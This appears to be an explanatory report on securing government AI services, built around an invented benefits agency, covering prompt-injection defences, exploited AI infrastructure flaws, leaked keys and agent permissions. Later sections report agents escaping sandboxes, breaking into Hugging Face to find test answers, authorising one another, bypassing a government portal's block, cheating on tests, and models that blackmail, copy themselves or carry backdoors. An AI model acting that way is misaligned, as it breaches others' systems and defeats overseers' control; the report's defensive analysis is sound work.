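David C would put more of the effort into safeguards that don't rely on a model. He quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the claims assistant could do only what the landlord may do while it reads the landlord's letter, which is little more than submit a document.

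Applying the rule strictly would prevent some useful work. The landlord has no right to see the claimant's file, so the assistant couldn't have his letter and her rent declaration in the same prompt, even though a caseworker would want it to compare them. The agency might reasonably relax the rule for reading and keep it for actions. The assistant could then compare the documents but couldn't send a letter, change a record or load an outside address while the landlord's text was in the prompt. Restricting actions in this way also limits the harm from an agent with more permissions than its job needs.

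Another option is to reduce the letter to fixed fields. One model with no tools reads the letter and fills in a short form stating whether it proves payment, for which month, and how much. Ordinary software rejects any entry that isn't a yes or no, a month or a sum of money, and passes on only the form. The landlord could still get a false "yes" onto the form, but he couldn't use it to extract medical notes or trigger a payment. However, the assistant can't answer a caseworker's question about anything the form leaves out, such as whether the landlord has mentioned a second tenant.

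Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more flexible design in 2025. It turns the user's request into a plan before any model reads the outside text. The software then carries out that plan, and a hostile letter can't add a step to it. This works well for a request like "check the March rent and draft a reminder", but poorly for "deal with whatever this letter asks for", because the right steps then depend on the letter.

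Human approval falls between the two approaches. A caseworker who must approve each outgoing letter can stop a bad one if she sees the letter and its real recipient. If she sees only the model's summary, approval offers little protection, because the contest attacks succeeded by pairing a harmful action with a harmless-looking reply. The software should therefore display the action itself, and the agency should require approval rarely enough that staff read each request.

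Logs help to catch attackers before they succeed. David C suggests watching for failed tool requests, which may be early attempts at an attack, and perhaps recording everything that goes into and out of the model. Full prompts contain claimants' details, so the agency could delete the prompts early and keep the tool requests, which usually contain less personal text, for longer.

No combination of these defences eliminates the risk, and David C concludes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate what remains. The invented agency could accept the risk for an assistant that finds and summarises documents for a caseworker who can check the originals. It would have a much weaker case for letting the same model read a landlord's letter and change the bank account that receives the rent.

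## How are AI services broken into or put out of action?

The attack in the landlord's letter reaches the invented benefits agency's claims assistant through text that the model reads. An intruder can instead attack the software around the model. The assistant depends on web pages, servers, passwords and other people's code, and attackers were exploiting all of these long before language models existed.

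### What an intruder gains at each layer

Orchestration software is the developers' name for the part of the assistant that works between the caseworker's screen and the model:

| Layer | What it does | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Shows the page where caseworkers type questions | The access of each caseworker whose session the intruder takes over |
| The assistant's own API | Carries questions from that page to the agency's software | Answers about any file, if the software doesn't check who is asking |
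| Orchestration software | Searches files, builds prompts, calls the model | The service account, the model key, the standing instructions and the log |
| Model server | Runs the model | Prompts and answers in readable form, and possibly the weights |
| Stored keys | Prove to other systems who is calling | Whatever each key opens, with no need to break in |

A common API security mistake is to check a caseworker's access rights only on the web page. Anyone on the network who learns the API's address can then bypass the page and ask about any claimant.

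The orchestration software is the most damaging layer for an intruder to control, because its service account can open all 2 million case files. At 20 files a second, an intruder could copy them all in about 28 hours. If caseworkers ask 20,000 questions a day and each question opens one file, the agency could cap the account at 40,000 files a day without disrupting their work. Copying every file would then take 50 days, and the account would reach its cap on the first day, which should alert the agency.

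The model server belongs to the cloud company, so the agency cannot inspect or repair it. An agency that runs an open-weight model has to protect the server on its own. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies from five countries, recommends that organisations in this position isolate the model from other software, allow only approved connections, keep the weights in a separate restricted zone, and have a way to cut all incoming connections in an emergency. The guidance is not meant for organisations that only use an AI system run by someone else. The invented agency falls between these two cases, since it runs the orchestration software but not the model.

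### Flaws in Ray and Langflow

Ray is a free program that spreads AI work, such as training or running a model, across many computers. Other programs send it jobs through an API, and by default it ran whatever code it received without requiring a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered this a design choice because it expected customers to keep Ray inside a closed network, but many put it on the open internet.

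In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using this opening since at least September 2023. They took passwords and keys for other services from the machines, and used the expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers had reported five flaws in 2023, and Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, which the attackers used. Because of the dispute, some scanning tools didn't report that flaw, so an agency could have scanned its servers and found nothing wrong. NCSC-IE isn't quite right to describe the attacks as exploiting several "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. It names OpenAI and Uber as users of Ray, not as victims, and no government is known to have been a victim.

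Langflow is a tool for building orchestration software by connecting boxes on a screen. The boxes can contain program code, so a Langflow server has to run code that its users send. It becomes dangerous when it runs code from people who haven't signed in. CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and at least four Langflow flaws are in it:

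| Flaw | How an attacker gets in | CISA's action |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A function for checking code required no login | Listed in May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A function for public projects also ran code supplied by the visitor | Agencies had to fix it by 8 April 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Weak checks on requests from other websites led to a function that runs code | Listed on 22 May 2026, with a deadline of 4 June |
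| CVE-2026-9198 | Several API functions, used in sequence, ran code without a login | Listed by 6 August 2026 |

The details of the last two come from Particle.news' *CISA Adds Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One to KEV* and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NCSC-IE writes that a Langflow flaw exposed thousands of installations in January 2025, but it cites CVE-2026-33017. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* quotes an explanation that this flaw is distinct from CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow's developers had already fixed by adding a login check. The January 2025 date fits neither flaw well. NCSC-IE probably means the 2026 flaw, since that is the one it cites, and has the date wrong, though it may have confused the two.

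According to Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline*, the security companies Endor Labs and Sysdig saw attackers exploiting CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, within about 20 hours of the public warning, although nobody had published a working attack. The attackers then stole files containing keys. Few agencies could have installed an update in that time, so a Langflow server is safer if strangers can't reach it.

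CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws apply to US federal civilian agencies, but CISA lists a flaw when there is evidence that it has been exploited anywhere, so a listing doesn't show that an agency lost data. The closest link to espionage comes from security reports that tie some exploitation of Langflow to MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group, but no government victim has been publicly named.

### AI-assisted break-ins at US agencies

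Attackers have started to automate the search for flaws like these. Artex uses AI agents to carry out hacking steps that used to need a person. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 to help organisations test their own defences, and hackers adapted it. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool typically launches many attacks on known flaws that the target hasn't repaired. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

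Reports of break-ins at three US government systems followed within two weeks:

- Intruders entered an unclassified system that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies use to analyse public material. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that they exposed some unclassified data. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the incident separately.
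- CNN reported an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database through which police forces share information on suspects. President Trump appeared to confirm it, but the FBI has made no public statement about it.
- The Agriculture Department said that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline.

None of the three is known to be an AI system. The spy agencies' system might contain AI, since it sifts large amounts of text and imagery, but no official has said so. The attackers used AI in these cases. The cases still matter for the claims assistant, because an unpatched Langflow server on the internet is the kind of target that Artex looks for.

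On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. According to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026), the officials pointed to the use of Artex, other forensic traces and the choice of targets. The use of Artex is weak evidence on its own, because Microsoft has also seen North Korean groups and criminal gangs using it. The security company SpyCloud found that activity on a server the hackers seemed to rent matched Chinese working hours, which hints at a link to China but is easy to fake.

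China denies responsibility for the break-ins. Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm* quotes the embassy spokesman Liu Chang, who called the claims "politically motivated disinformation". No US agency has publicly blamed China, and the officials who blamed it spoke anonymously. Another reason for caution is that in August the Justice Department had to correct an announcement about another Chinese hacking case to say that the Senate and the Federal Reserve had been targeted but not breached.

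The evidence that attackers use AI against governments in general is firmer. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates such campaigns against government and law enforcement to at least October. "Super intelligence" is the term a presidential order requires for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies.

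### Leaked keys

An intruder who finds a working key can get into an AI service without exploiting a software flaw. In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had published a key belonging to xAI, the company behind the Grok models. The key was in a program called agent.py that Elez had put on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and it gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

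GitGuardian, a company that searches GitHub for leaked secrets, alerted Elez. He took the program down, but the key still worked. Deleting a published key does little, because automated scanners may have copied it within minutes. Somebody has to cancel it at the service that issued it.

The leak drew attention largely because Elez, a government employee, had worked with sensitive databases at several agencies. The leaked key gave access to xAI's models, not to those databases, and there is no public evidence that it exposed government records or led to a breach of a government AI system.

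The invented agency's assistant has two keys, and the theft of each would have very different results. With the key to the commercial model, a thief could send his own prompts at the agency's expense. Depending on the service, he might also be able to read files or conversations stored there. With the service account's key, he could read every case file, provided he could reach the file store. If a developer treats both as "the API keys" and saves them in one settings file, a thief who gets that file has both.

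Attackers can also use stolen model keys for further attacks. Artex relies on outside models, so a thief could run it on the agency's account, and the supplier's records would then show the agency as the user. The FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an AI-driven intrusion, so a key found on one server may be used against the next within seconds.

The obvious defence is to keep keys out of code, but people forget to. An agency can limit the damage from a leaked key by making each key expire within hours, work only from the agency's own servers, and give access only to what one program needs. With those limits, a key exposed on GitHub would probably be useless before anyone found it.

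### Malicious packages

Developers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public libraries such as npm (for the JavaScript language) and PyPI (for Python). One package often installs dozens of others, and the developer has probably not read any of them.

NCSC-IE describes a 2025 campaign by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, which used both libraries. It worked roughly like this:

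1. The hackers published packages that looked useful or dull.
2. Posing as recruiters, they contacted developers and sent them a coding task as part of a job application.
3. The task needed one of the packages, so running it installed the hackers' code.
4. That code gave them remote control of the developer's computer, with whatever passwords and keys were on it.

The security company ReversingLabs counted 192 malicious packages in a campaign of this kind. One of them, bigmathutils, had about 10,000 downloads before a new version added the malicious code, so a developer who checked the first version would have found nothing harmful.

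The recruiters' tasks were about cryptocurrency, and the hackers probably wanted money. No government victim is known. Still, a contractor who builds the claims assistant might well do a coding task for a job application on the laptop that holds the agency's keys.

Attackers have also targeted AI software directly. PyTorch is a widely used program for building AI models. Linux users who installed its test version through Python's standard installer between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious package called torchtriton. An attacker had put the package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, and the installer installed the public copy instead of the genuine one. The malicious package sent passwords and personal files to the attacker.

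An agency can keep its own library of approved packages and let developers install only from that. It can also wait a week or so before accepting a new version, since researchers often find malicious ones within days. But some new versions repair flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the agency needs a way to accept those sooner.

### Denial of service and runaway bills

Attackers have long put websites out of action by flooding them with requests. A language model is easier to overload because a single request can require a lot of computation. It is also usually a paid service, so an attack may run up charges before it causes an outage.

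Suppose a supplier charges $5 per million input tokens, and someone sends the claims assistant 50 requests a second of 100,000 tokens each, about the length of a short novel:

50 × 100,000 = 5 million tokens a second

5 million tokens × $5 per million = $25 a second, or $90,000 an hour

If staff ask 20,000 questions a day at 5,000 tokens each, a normal day costs $500. The attacker would run up that much every 20 seconds. Over the 62 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, the bill would reach about $5.6 million.

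This is close to a worst case, because most suppliers limit how many tokens a customer can send each minute, and 300 million a minute is more than many accounts allow. But a large government customer may have negotiated higher limits so that its own staff never hit them. In 2024 Sysdig described criminals who used stolen cloud passwords to run language models at their victims' expense, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

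The agency can set several limits of its own. The table assumes that the attacker has taken over one caseworker's account, and each row adds a limit to those above it:

| Limit | Most the attacker can spend |
|---|---|
| None | $90,000 an hour |
| 10 requests a minute per account | $300 an hour |
| 20,000 tokens per request | $60 an hour |
| $5 a day per account | $5 a day |

An ordinary caseworker's ten questions cost 25 cents, so she should rarely reach any of these limits. The agency could also cap its total spending at $2,000 a day, four times the normal amount. On its own, that cap would stop the $90,000-an-hour attack after 80 seconds, but it would also switch off the assistant for all 4,000 staff until the next day. The attacker would then have caused an outage instead of a large bill. If the agency also kept the $5 limit, he would need about 400 accounts to reach the cap.

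The per-account limits apply only to requests that pass through the agency's software. Someone with the stolen model key can call the supplier directly, and then only the limits in the supplier's settings apply. The agency therefore needs a cap in both places.

An outsider might be able to run up the bill without an account or a key. If the assistant automatically reads every incoming document, a thousand uploads of 100,000 tokens each would add $500, doubling the day's bill. The same can happen by accident. A program that resends every failed request without a pause will multiply its own traffic when the supplier's service is already having trouble.

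An agency that runs its own model server pays no charge per token, but its hardware has a fixed capacity. If the server can read 200,000 tokens a second, two of the attacker's requests each second will use all of that capacity, and every caseworker's question will have to wait. Limits on the length and number of requests also help here, but a spending cap does not.

### Outages without an attacker

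Services also fail without anyone attacking them. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. Customers of public bodies, including Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, had trouble reaching online services.

AWS later said the cause was a conflict between two copies of an automated program that updated the internet address of one of its databases in Virginia. One copy was running late and overwrote newer settings with old ones, and the other then deleted the old ones as out of date. The database was still working, but it had no address, so nothing could reach it, including the many other AWS services that depended on it. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but some of those services took most of the day to recover.

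A similar fault could stop the claims assistant, although this one did not involve an AI model. The agency's software must look up the address of the model's API before it can send a question. If the lookup fails, caseworkers get no answers, even if the model server, the case files and the agency's network are all working.

In the first hours of an outage, an agency may not be able to tell a fault from an attack. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes several US disruptions in November 2026, including a Microsoft 365 outage and an hours-long halt to flights nationwide. The flight halt came on the same day as the FBI's alert about Artex, but no evidence has linked Artex to any of the outages. The Straits Times reports that officials attributed the flight halt to router maintenance.

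After a fault, the agency wants to reconnect as soon as the supplier recovers, but after a break-in it should keep the connection closed until it has replaced the keys and checked what the intruder changed. Its logs can help it tell which has happened, but only if staff can read them while the cloud is down.

A contract for a second model would keep the assistant running through some outages. It would not have helped on 20 October if both suppliers had depended on the same AWS services. An agency can find out whether its suppliers share services only by asking them. Caseworkers will also be unable to open files by hand if the file store uses the same cloud service to sign them in.

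## What changes when the system can act on its own?

The invented benefits agency's claims assistant is a search tool, so when a cloud fault stops it, caseworkers go back to reading files. Suppose the agency later turns it into an agent that can update claims, send letters and start payments. Caseworkers read the old assistant's answers and might spot a mistake, but the agent can act on a wrong answer before anyone has read it.

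### Tools, standing credentials and long runs

A tool is software that the model can trigger, such as a program that changes an address or sends a letter. The agency chooses which tools the agent has, but the model's output determines when they run and on which records. Tools also return text to the prompt, so each one is another possible route for prompt injection.

The agent needs a service account to use its tools. The account's key is usually a standing credential, which works even when the agent has no task that needs it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, favour just-in-time access, which software grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. At the invented agency, the agent could handle a letter about one claimant with a key that opens only her file, for ten minutes. A thief who stole that key would get one file instead of 2 million. The agency would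 then have to guard the software that issues the keys, since anyone who controlled it could open every file.

An agent may also take dozens of steps before a person looks at its work. Suppose a scan is blurred and the agent reads "Flat 12" as "Flat 2". It updates the claimant's address and, later in the same run, sends her award letter there. It has permission to do both, but the letter reveals her income and diagnosis to her neighbour. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn of this pattern, in which separately authorised steps add up to an outcome that nobody approved.

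NCSC-IE uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. The claims agent would have too many functions if it had a tool for deleting files, which no claim requires. It would have too many permissions if its address tool could change files other than the one it was working on. It would have too much autonomy if it could send medical details to a new address before anyone confirmed the move. Fixing only one of these problems may still leave the system exposed through the others.

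### How one error becomes many

An AI agent that misunderstands a rule will probably repeat the mistake on every similar claim, whereas a caseworker might get 20 claims wrong before a colleague notices.

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a day and staff check 50 of them at random. Each wrong change has a 1 in 200 chance of being checked, so on average the agent makes about 200 wrong changes before staff see one, however rare errors are. If one change in 500 is wrong, the agent makes 20 errors a day and staff see the first one after about ten days on average. There is a 5% chance that 600 errors go through first. Doubling the number of checks halves both the wait and the number of errors made before staff see one, but only if they recognise an error when they see it.

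The service account's access rights determine how much damage each error can do. Suppose the agent is merging two duplicate records for one claimant, and its command matches her name but leaves out her date of birth. If the account can change all 2 million files, the agent could merge the records of every claimant who shares her name, whereas an account limited to her records would confine the damage to those. An hourly cap on the number of records the account can change would also limit this kind of damage, without anyone having to predict the error.

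Automated software could cause widespread damage long before there were AI agents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion. The cause was an ordinary software update, not an AI agent, so it is misleading for them to blame "a single ungoverned automated agent". The outage is still good evidence of how much damage one mistake can do when software has deep access to millions of machines and nothing slows it down.

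### A tax-refund fraud, step by step

In one of NCSC-IE's fictional scenarios, a tax authority uses agents to sort cases, apply tax rules and take follow-up action across its filing systems. The agents use a commercial cloud model and open-source software. A criminal exploits a flaw in the orchestration software and takes control of the agents. NCSC-IE describes what the criminal does but not what the agents have permission to do, so the second and third columns here are inferences.

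| What happens | Permission that makes it possible | What would prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal takes control of the agents | None, since this step uses a software flaw | Fast repairs, and no access from the internet |
| The agents bypass fraud detection | The agents decide whether the fraud check runs | The payment system runs the check on every refund |
| They switch off warnings on suspicious returns | They can clear warnings as well as raise them | Only staff can clear a warning |
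| They trigger refunds | They can start a payment without approval | An official approves each refund above a set amount |
| They do this at scale | Nothing limits the number or total value of refunds | A daily cap that the agents can't change |
| They misclassify genuine returns | They can overwrite a return's status | The system keeps the old status so that staff can restore it |
| The criminal copies taxpayers' data | The agents can read many files and connect to outside addresses | Access to one case at a time, and a short list of approved connections |

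Only the first step needs a software flaw. After that, the criminal uses permissions that the tax authority granted. Even without a criminal involved, an agent that misread a new tax rule could use the same permissions to clear warnings and pay bad refunds.

A careful tax office wouldn't let one official both clear a fraud warning and release the refund. The authority could apply this rule by giving the two jobs to separate agents. That would help against a mistake by one agent, but not much against this criminal, who controls the software that runs both. The fraud check and the cap are therefore safer in the payment system, which the agents can send requests to but can't alter.

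### The advice of six cyber agencies

In spring 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It divides the risks into five categories. The table's definitions follow a summary by the NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, and the examples apply them to the invented claims agent.

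| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access makes any break-in worse | A stolen key can change any of 2 million files |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up creates weaknesses | The software checks the agent's rights only at start-up, so access that staff withdraw at noon still works at five |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | Told to shorten the queue, it rejects every claim with a missing document |
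| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass failures to one another | One agent misreads a rent figure and another pays it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents handled a refused claim, and their logs don't show which one got it wrong |

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than automating it.

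Taken literally, this rules out nearly everything the claims agent was built for. A claimant's file contains details of her income and often her health, so any task that requires opening it is sensitive. The benefits agency could still use agents to find broken links on its public website, book meeting rooms or test new software on made-up claimants.

But the guidance isn't consistent on this point. Its conclusion tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies they will move on to others. It also recommends safeguards for high-stakes actions, such as approval by a person as well as by several agents, which an organisation following the strict rule would never need. The governments behind the guidance have already gone further. The NSA is part of the US Department of War, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built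 by staff on that department's GenAI.mil platform may work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

The looser reading is more useful to a benefits office, provided it also follows the advice to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The six agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the claims agent, the result might look like this:

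| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a file | Yes | The agent may act alone |
| Change an address | Yes, but not letters already sent there | The claimant confirms first |
| Pay a claim | Only by recovering money that the claimant may have spent | A caseworker approves |
| Stop a payment | The agency can pay later, but the claimant may already have missed her rent | A caseworker approves |
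| Delete a file | Only from a backup | The agent has no tool for it |

An agency could easily misclassify stopping a payment as reversible, because the effect on its own budget can be reversed. But a family that has lost its flat because the payment stopped can't get it back with a late payment.

Requiring approval may reduce efficiency less than expected. If 2,000 actions a day need approval and each takes a caseworker two minutes, approvals take about 67 hours a day, or nine full-time staff out of 4,000. This estimate holds only if two minutes is enough time to open the evidence. Under the guidance, people must also decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself can skip the check.

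### Harm without an attacker

Some agents have broken into systems or misused them without being told to. In a 2025 case that NCSC-IE describes, the developers of a research project called the Agentic Learning Ecosystem traced unusual network traffic to an agent that had started mining cryptocurrency on their computers. The agent had used insecure connections to get out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. NCSC-IE lists the case under deployment, but it happened during training, so it is better evidence about the safety of development environments than about agents in daily use.

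#### The Hugging Face breach

In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could hack, on isolated computers and with weaker safeguards than its customers get. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. The agents exploited flaws in a service that supplied software to the isolated computers, and used the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to their test exercises and copied a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers'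 data.

The agents were stuck, mostly on exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 exercises, but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more. A claims agent could face similar pressure if it were told to settle every claim within five days, including claims whose documents were lost in the post. The agency should let it hand a case back to staff and count that as a proper result.

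Agents also took permission from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, although they were copies of the same model. At the benefits agency, approvals should arrive through a channel that only staff can write to, so no agent can approve another's payment.

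One team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI was not running its monitor of models' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

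A customer's agent would probably be much less likely to do this. In a later test, OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise its surroundings by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on hacking exercises rather than office work. The result suggests that an agency writing its own software around a model should test the two together, because the supplier's safety figures may depend on software the agency has left out.

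#### Government tests and government websites

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a smaller incident in the same month while testing whether models could break into simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and in 19 cases they went beyond the limits of the test. Two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026), and the rest involved another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a key that another agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside services. The institute considers the instructions a possible cause, because they named several systems as out of bounds but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

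On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. Human Resources Director's *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were trying to answer questions about Australia during an internal evaluation. The portal blocked the agent, but the agent got around the block. It reached unpublished health statistics and internal file names, but apparently no individual's Medicare details. According to Australian officials cited in the AI Incident Database, the agent also wrote files to an internal server. If so, the incident affected the system's integrity as well as its confidentiality, and Services Australia had to check for both changes and leaks.

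OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to the agency's public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long". Services Australia took another five days to pass the matter to the national cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. An agency can write a duty to report incidents into a supplier's contract, but that could have helped here only if Services Australia was a customer. Any public body with a website may now need an address where AI companies can report such incidents, and someone to read the reports.

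The known American cases are milder. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the information was public and that OpenAI found no use of the commission's passwords or changes to its systems. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites in five states, but couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

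The agents that reached the Australian and American sites belonged to a company. In Britain, a government body ran the agents, but it was testing them, not using them to deliver a service. These cases show that agents can harm a public body from outside, and that capable models sometimes get round barriers to finish a task. They don't show how often an agency's own agent would get round barriers while using the agency's credentials. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports former officials' warning that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could all open similar paths into government networks.

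### Is a misaligned model an insider?

A misaligned model has goals or takes actions that depart from what its developers or users intended. Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat such a model as an insider risk, as they do staff who leak secrets or sabotage systems. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, so their employer could benefit if governments took the advice.

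Pistillo and colleagues start from official American definitions, which describe an insider as someone with authorised access who uses it to cause harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". This includes careless staff as well as spies, so the idea can be applied to a model without settling whether it has intentions. Agencies are now giving models access to sensitive files, restricted networks and staff. In research tests, models have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail, copied themselves, lied and tried to disable oversight. But most insider-risk rules refer to "a person", so they may not cover a model that does the same things. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that agencies should test models in conditions close to their intended use, monitor them continuously, limit the harm they can do if monitoring fails, and decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to withdraw a model's access.

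One objection to treating a model as an insider threat is that a model which misbehaves in a test built to provoke it may not do so at work. A stronger objection is that insider programmes rely on features that people and models don't share. These programmes look into a person's past, debts and foreign contacts, and deter wrongdoing with the threat of dismissal or prison. None of this carries over to a model. One dishonest caseworker among 4,000 is an exception, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. A supplier can also replace a vetted model overnight. On this view, an agency should treat the model as software that it can't fully trust and cut its permissions to the minimum. The six cyber agencies similarly recommend handling AI within existing cyber security rather than as a separate discipline.

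Cutting permissions is the right first step, but it can't prevent harm through the permissions that remain. An agent that processes claims must be able to change them, and the access log won't show whether a change was right. Insider programmes were built to deal with misuse of authorised access, and their practice of monitoring what trusted users do is worth copying. Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risks from insiders and AI agents "functionally indistinguishable", but their case for monitoring doesn't depend on it.

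Vetting also works differently for a model, and in one respect it is easier. An agency can't put a job applicant through a thousand staged temptations, but it can do that to a model in an afternoon. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt-injection contests, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. East Money, a Chinese financial news site, also reported on the cheating rates. The table gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, across 25 scenarios, for the model that cheated least, the two that cheated most and two in between:

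| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model could matter as much as many of the safeguards around it. In these tests, knowing which company made a model was little help in predicting how often it cheated. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, and the model that cheated least comes from the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Twenty-five scenarios can't represent benefits work in any detail, so the percentages don't predict how many claims an agent would mishandle. Before launch, the benefits agency could run its own test by giving each candidate model a few hundred made-up claims with no proof of rent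 and counting how often it marks the proof as received.

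## How can a model be tampered with, and could the agency tell?

A test on a few hundred made-up claims with no proof of rent would catch a model that often marks missing proof as received. It would probably miss a model that does so only when a letter contains a particular phrase. That flaw is called a backdoor, and an attacker could have planted it years before the fictional benefits agency bought the model, or as late as the night before the agency started using it.

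### Where tampering can happen

An attacker can tamper with a system's training data, its weights, the files and code that come with the model, or the documents it retrieves. Each needs different access:

| Place | Who could reach it | Example at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes web pages, or staff who prepare examples for fine-tuning | A contractor adds old claims that contain an odd phrase and labels them all genuine |
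| Model weights | An intruder or insider on the supplier's or the agency's servers | Someone replaces the approved model file with a retrained copy |
| Files and code | Anyone who publishes a model or package that developers download | Loading a new model also runs a program that copies passwords |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can send the agency a document or edit a shared folder | Someone changes the rent limit in a guidance note |

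Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains why malicious code and poisoned weights need different checks. Code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, but it is ordinary malware, so malware scanners can look for it. The fake PyTorch component of December 2022 was a similar code-based attack. Poisoned weights are a long list of numbers, as clean weights are, so a malware scanner has no malicious program to find.

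*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less accurate or slower, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a constant political slant, like the one researchers looked for in Chinese models, or a backdoor. The paper also describes "secret loyalties", where a model would work out for itself how to advance an attacker's interests, without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne expected this from future models, not those available when they wrote.

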